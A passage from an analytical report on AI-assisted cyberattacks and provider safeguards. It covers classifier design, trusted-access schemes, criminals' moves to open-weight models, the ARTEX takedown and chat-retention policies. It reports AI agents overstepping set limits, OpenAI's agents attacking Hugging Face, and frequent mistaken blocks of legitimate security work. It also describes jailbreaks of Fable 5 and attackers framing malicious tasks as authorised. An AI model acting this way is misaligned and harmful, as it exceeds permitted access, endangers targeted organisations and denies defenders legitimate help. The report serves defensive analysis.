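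Phishing offers a rough test of whether this help matters. It accounted for 44% of the cases in which the banned users sought help getting into a system, more than any other method. Yet attackers got in through phishing in 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may improve the English of less experienced groups without making their messages more successful. In *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the security practitioner Munera (2026) argues more broadly that the same groups are using the same techniques faster, and that organisations should stop treating AI as a separate threat.

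The phishing comparison has two weaknesses. If phishing stayed at 16% of breaches while the total number of breaches grew, the number of successful phishing attacks would still rise. Verizon also acknowledges that it would miss a rise in fraud against ordinary people, because it leaves out attacks on individuals that cannot be linked to a loss by an organisation.

The finding about familiar techniques is solid, but it concerns only whether the techniques are new, and AI may mainly contribute speed or labour. GTG-1002, which received the maximum risk score of 100, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. When an attacker targets ten organisations at once, the attack can look ordinary to each of them.

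The sceptics' best evidence is also getting old. The breaches in Verizon's report run only to October 2025, before most of the attacks by AI agents listed in Miessler's register, and its researchers warned that their assessment might be obsolete by publication. The report is inconsistent as well. Its main text says companies do not need to reinvent their defences, but its review of the year calls VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days, "a point of no return".

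If Verizon keeps to its usual dates, its next report will cover November 2025 to October 2026 and will be the first to include a full year of such attacks. Sceptics would find it hard to dismiss a sudden change in how attackers get in or how many victims they reach. But investigators could attribute that change to AI only if they checked every breach for AI use and recorded whether they found it.

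## How providers detect misuse, restrict access and handle stored chats

Many of the attacks in those counts came to light because an AI company noticed how someone was using its model. To catch attackers, companies scan users' conversations and store them for some time. But storing conversations also exposes other users' chats to theft.

### Refusals, classifiers and investigators

Developers train their models to refuse to help with attacks. Classifiers also check requests and answers during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead.

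These checks can miss an attack that someone has divided into harmless-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did. Companies also look for patterns across many conversations, and people investigate what the software flags. Anthropic gets further leads from intelligence partners and public sources. It bans accounts, shares relevant findings with governments and other companies, and uses each case to improve its classifiers. OpenAI can also restrict users without banning them. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

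A banned attacker can open a new account or buy access from a reseller, so a ban may only delay them. A ban has more effect when the account supports a service sold to other criminals, because it interrupts all of that service's customers at once. Google found that one such service, Xanthorox, relied on commercial AI models, although its sellers advertised it to criminals as an independent model.

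Deciding what to block is hard because much security work is "dual use", meaning that both attackers and defenders do it. Anthropic has published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
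| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure programming, studying malware, responding to a break-in | Allow |

High-risk work is the hardest to screen for misuse, because security testers and attackers differ only in their purpose and whether they have the system owner's permission, and a classifier cannot verify either. The amateur who breached 14 companies, for example, told his agents that the work was legitimate.

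### What the safeguards catch and what they wrongly block

The Hacker News (2026) reported on an outside test in which Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits or avoiding detection. The testers also tried 30 publicly known ways around the safeguards. But they sent each request on its own, whereas real attackers work over many sessions, so the result does not show how well the safeguards would withstand a month-long campaign.

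Within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June, Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic responded that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known method, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks unreported methods. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

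At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions included a block, a figure that covers both correct and mistaken blocks. Most blocked users are probably innocent, because attackers are rare. Suppose 4% of sessions include a block and one session in 1,000 belongs to an attacker. Out of 100,000 sessions, 4,000 would include a block but only 100 would belong to attackers. Even if the classifiers caught every attacker, at least 3,900 of the blocked sessions would be legitimate.

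Much of this disruption affects security workers. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) described researchers whose work Claude had interrupted partway through. Earlier messages in a conversation could cause Claude to reject even a simple follow-up, so they had to start again. One called it "absolutely obnoxious". Users made similar complaints about a later model, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. These complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

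Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also lets every user search source code for flaws. But the card also reports that Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of permission somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

Nobody knows what share of real attacks the safeguards miss, because a company cannot count attacks it never noticed. After its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested its public safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. This conclusion may be right, but it is harder to show that safeguards would stop attacks that nobody has identified.

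### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it wanted to give the software industry time to prepare for a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, many of which provide services such as power, water and healthcare.

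Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He cited the thousands of serious flaws the model had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If anyone could have used the model from the first day, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before software makers had fixed them.

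But the head start was short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and within weeks AISI found GPT-5.5 roughly comparable on its tests. Finding a flaw also protects people only once someone fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. In its June announcement, Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired.

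The restriction also gave a private company the power to choose which defenders to help first. About 200 organisations were in the programme after the expansion, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported difficulties in the rollout to the US government, including at an important cybersecurity agency.

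On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. The work may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but outsiders had little time to check it.

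The export controls then showed that defenders can easily lose a tool they rely on. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. This affected the National Security Agency, which was using the latest Mythos model. On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

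### Trusted access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI now relax some safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, studying malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
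| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing and exploit writing | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations that want Red Team access must also confirm that they run background checks and prove that they do this kind of work. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized level with the US government. The company bans extortion and mass destruction of data at every level, and warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work.

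Identity checks help establish who is asking, which classifiers cannot do, but they also exclude some legitimate people. Even a skilled independent tester cannot get Red Team access, and a small firm may need two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

OpenAI's scheme works in a similar way. OpenAI gives the example of a request for code that exploits a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered defensive help instead, while the version for verified defenders wrote a demonstration. In August OpenAI added two levels called Blue and Red to its Daybreak security programme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. Such training is needed, as the agents and people in Yu and colleagues'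 experiment went outside such limits 505 times.

A verified account is also more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense access to use a second login check and replace their API keys every seven days. From 15 December it will stop accepting API keys for Defense access. These rules should make stolen access less useful, but they cannot stop an authorised employee from misusing the account.

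### Whether refusals stop criminals or move them elsewhere

ReliaQuest (2026), an American security company, studied how criminals use AI and found that they regularly complained about refusals. One forum member called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". ReliaQuest concluded that criminals had come to prefer open-weight models without restrictions, including versions of Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. These models are less capable than the best commercial ones, but they behave more predictably and a provider cannot cut off access partway through a job.

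The research is good evidence that refusals cause trouble for criminals. A criminal who switches to a weaker model loses some ability, at least until open-weight models close the several-month gap that AISI measured. But forum complaints don't show how many attacks the refusals prevented. A criminal who gave up might have written the same complaint as one who switched to Qwen, and one whose requests Claude accepted had no reason to complain.

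Other evidence suggests that most criminals have not switched to open models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) quotes an expert who said in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because running an open model takes technical skill and computing power. Check Point Research (2026) found criminals "exploring" models on their own machines to avoid bans and moderation. Rapid7 (2026) reports that criminal AI services typically repackage commercial services or adapt open-weight models, so many are less independent than they look.

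*Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, examined more than 7,400 posts about AI on criminal sites. Over 77% were about ways around the restrictions on public models. This figure doesn't show how well the restrictions work, because people would discuss getting around them only if the restrictions were a nuisance and the models were still worth using.

Refusals therefore probably slow down people who lack the skill to run their own models and push some of those who have it towards weaker tools. To find out whether refusals reduce the total number of attacks, researchers would need to compare the number of attacks, including those using other models, before and after a company tightened its safeguards.

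Criminals who do switch are harder to observe, and they have many models to choose from. The security company ThreatDown (2026) found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as unrestricted. People downloaded them over 22 million times in 30 days. Most of these downloads may have nothing to do with crime, and one person can account for many of them.

### Copies of ARTEX after its removal

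Attack software is just as hard to withdraw. The ARTEX framework uses a language model to carry out penetration tests, and security companies had linked it to attacks by government-aligned groups. On 8 October 2026 its developer removed it from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Someone published an English translation there the same day, and by 24 November users had made more than 6,900 copies of it on the site.

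The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports the security company Intezer's count of ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. Intezer found 8,427 between June and late November, and 90% of them first appeared after ARTEX was taken down. New panels rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the takedown.

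Many of the 8,427 panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and a panel that moved to a new address was counted twice, so the total is not the number of attackers. Half the panels were reachable for no more than about eight days, and about 4,200 were online in the last week of the count.

The numbers also don't show that the removal caused the growth, because ARTEX was already spreading quickly. Intezer had found 831 panels before 8 October. If fewer than 10 a week appeared until the end of August, most of the 831 must have appeared in the following five or six weeks. The removal evidently failed to stop the spread, and publicity about the removal may have contributed to it.

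An AI company can still ban an attacker who connects ARTEX to its model, but not one who uses an open-weight model.

### The open letter on a "limited window"

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. It also argues that there is "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", but does not say how long that window will last. The signatories want leaders of every organisation to treat defence as an immediate priority, governments to fund it, and AI companies to give defenders access, money and training.

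According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), the letter's signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Cisco, as well as banks and insurers. Many sell AI or security products, so they would gain customers if organisations took the advice. Sophos, a security company that welcomed the letter, is a partner in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's defence programmes. Banks and insurers have a different interest, since they lose money when attacks succeed.

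OpenAI had a further reason to emphasise defence. The letter followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out. A week after the letter, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support for defenders of essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Hospitals and water companies may well need the help, but subsidised access also introduces them to OpenAI's products.

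The warning is still credible. It fits AISI's test results, and Britain's NCSC later reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. Much of the advice, such as fixing known flaws and limiting who can reach important systems, would be sensible even without AI. But the signatories did not ask AI companies to delay or limit the release of more capable models, which would also have given defenders more time. They did not discuss how to protect the conversations these companies store, either.

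### How long companies keep chats and who can read them

In late 2025, the published rules for personal accounts on three major chatbots differed considerably.

| Chatbot | Saved chats | Deleted or temporary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI needs them for security or legal reasons |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them; up to five years for training, with permission | Deleted chats up to 30 days | Up to two years if flagged for breaking the rules |
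| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Temporary chats up to 72 hours | Up to three years if a person has reviewed them |

OpenAI allowed authorised staff and contractors to read chats for purposes such as investigating abuse. In August 2025 it said a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. Anthropic said its staff could not read chats by default, but could read them to enforce its rules. Google separated a selection of Gemini chats from users' accounts before human reviewers, some of them contractors, read them.

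A court can override a company's promise to delete chats. On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the chats as possible evidence. The order covered chats from most personal accounts, including chats that users had deleted, but not those from ChatGPT Enterprise or from business customers whose agreements ruled out storage.

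OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and it returned to its usual deletion schedule, but it still had to keep the chats it had already preserved. In November the court also ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a higher judge upheld that decision in January 2026. No one has reported a leak of the preserved chats, but for more than four months, deleting a chat did not guarantee that OpenAI would erase it.

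Security workers who join Anthropic's verification programme must generally let the company retain their data so that it can monitor misuse. They may be discussing flaws that their employers have not yet fixed, so their chats would be unusually valuable to a thief. An earlier version of the application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations that had arranged for their data not to be stored. The current rules make an exception for internal work by organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would reduce the amount exposed by a single break-in at Anthropic.

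### Private options and what they cost in detection

Users who want more privacy have several options, each of which leaves investigators with less to work with.

| Option | What the provider keeps | What it can still detect |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | The text, for days or weeks | Most misuse, while it has the text |
| No data retention | Nothing after it answers, if it keeps its promise | Dangerous requests as they arrive, but few patterns over time |
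| Encrypted storage | Chats it cannot read | Dangerous requests as they arrive, if it checks them |
| Model on the user's own computer | Nothing | Nothing |

A temporary chat is the privacy measure that interferes least with detecting misuse. It does not appear in the account's history, so someone who later takes over the account cannot read it there. An intruder on the provider's servers might still find it before the provider deletes it.

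Services that keep no data offer more protection, but the breaches at Fireworks and the providers Dragos tested showed the limits of that protection. Encryption protects saved chats from a thief who copies the provider's database. The Swiss company Proton says it cannot read the stored conversations of its chatbot, Lumo, though its servers must still read each question to answer it.

Running a model on the user's own computer protects the chats from anyone who breaks into a provider, but not from an infostealer on that computer. Local models are also usually weaker than the best commercial models.

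The conflict between privacy and detection depends partly on how long providers keep chats. Anthropic took about 24 days to detect GTG-1002 and work out the size of its operation. Thirty days of records would have been enough for that investigation, and storing everyone's chats for years would have added little.

Companies have a better reason to keep flagged chats longer, because attackers return and investigators compare cases. But if most flagged users are innocent, as in the example of 4,000 blocked sessions, an archive of these chats will mostly contain legitimate work. Much of it will come from people whose job is to find security flaws, and anyone who stole the archive could learn about those flaws before they are fixed.
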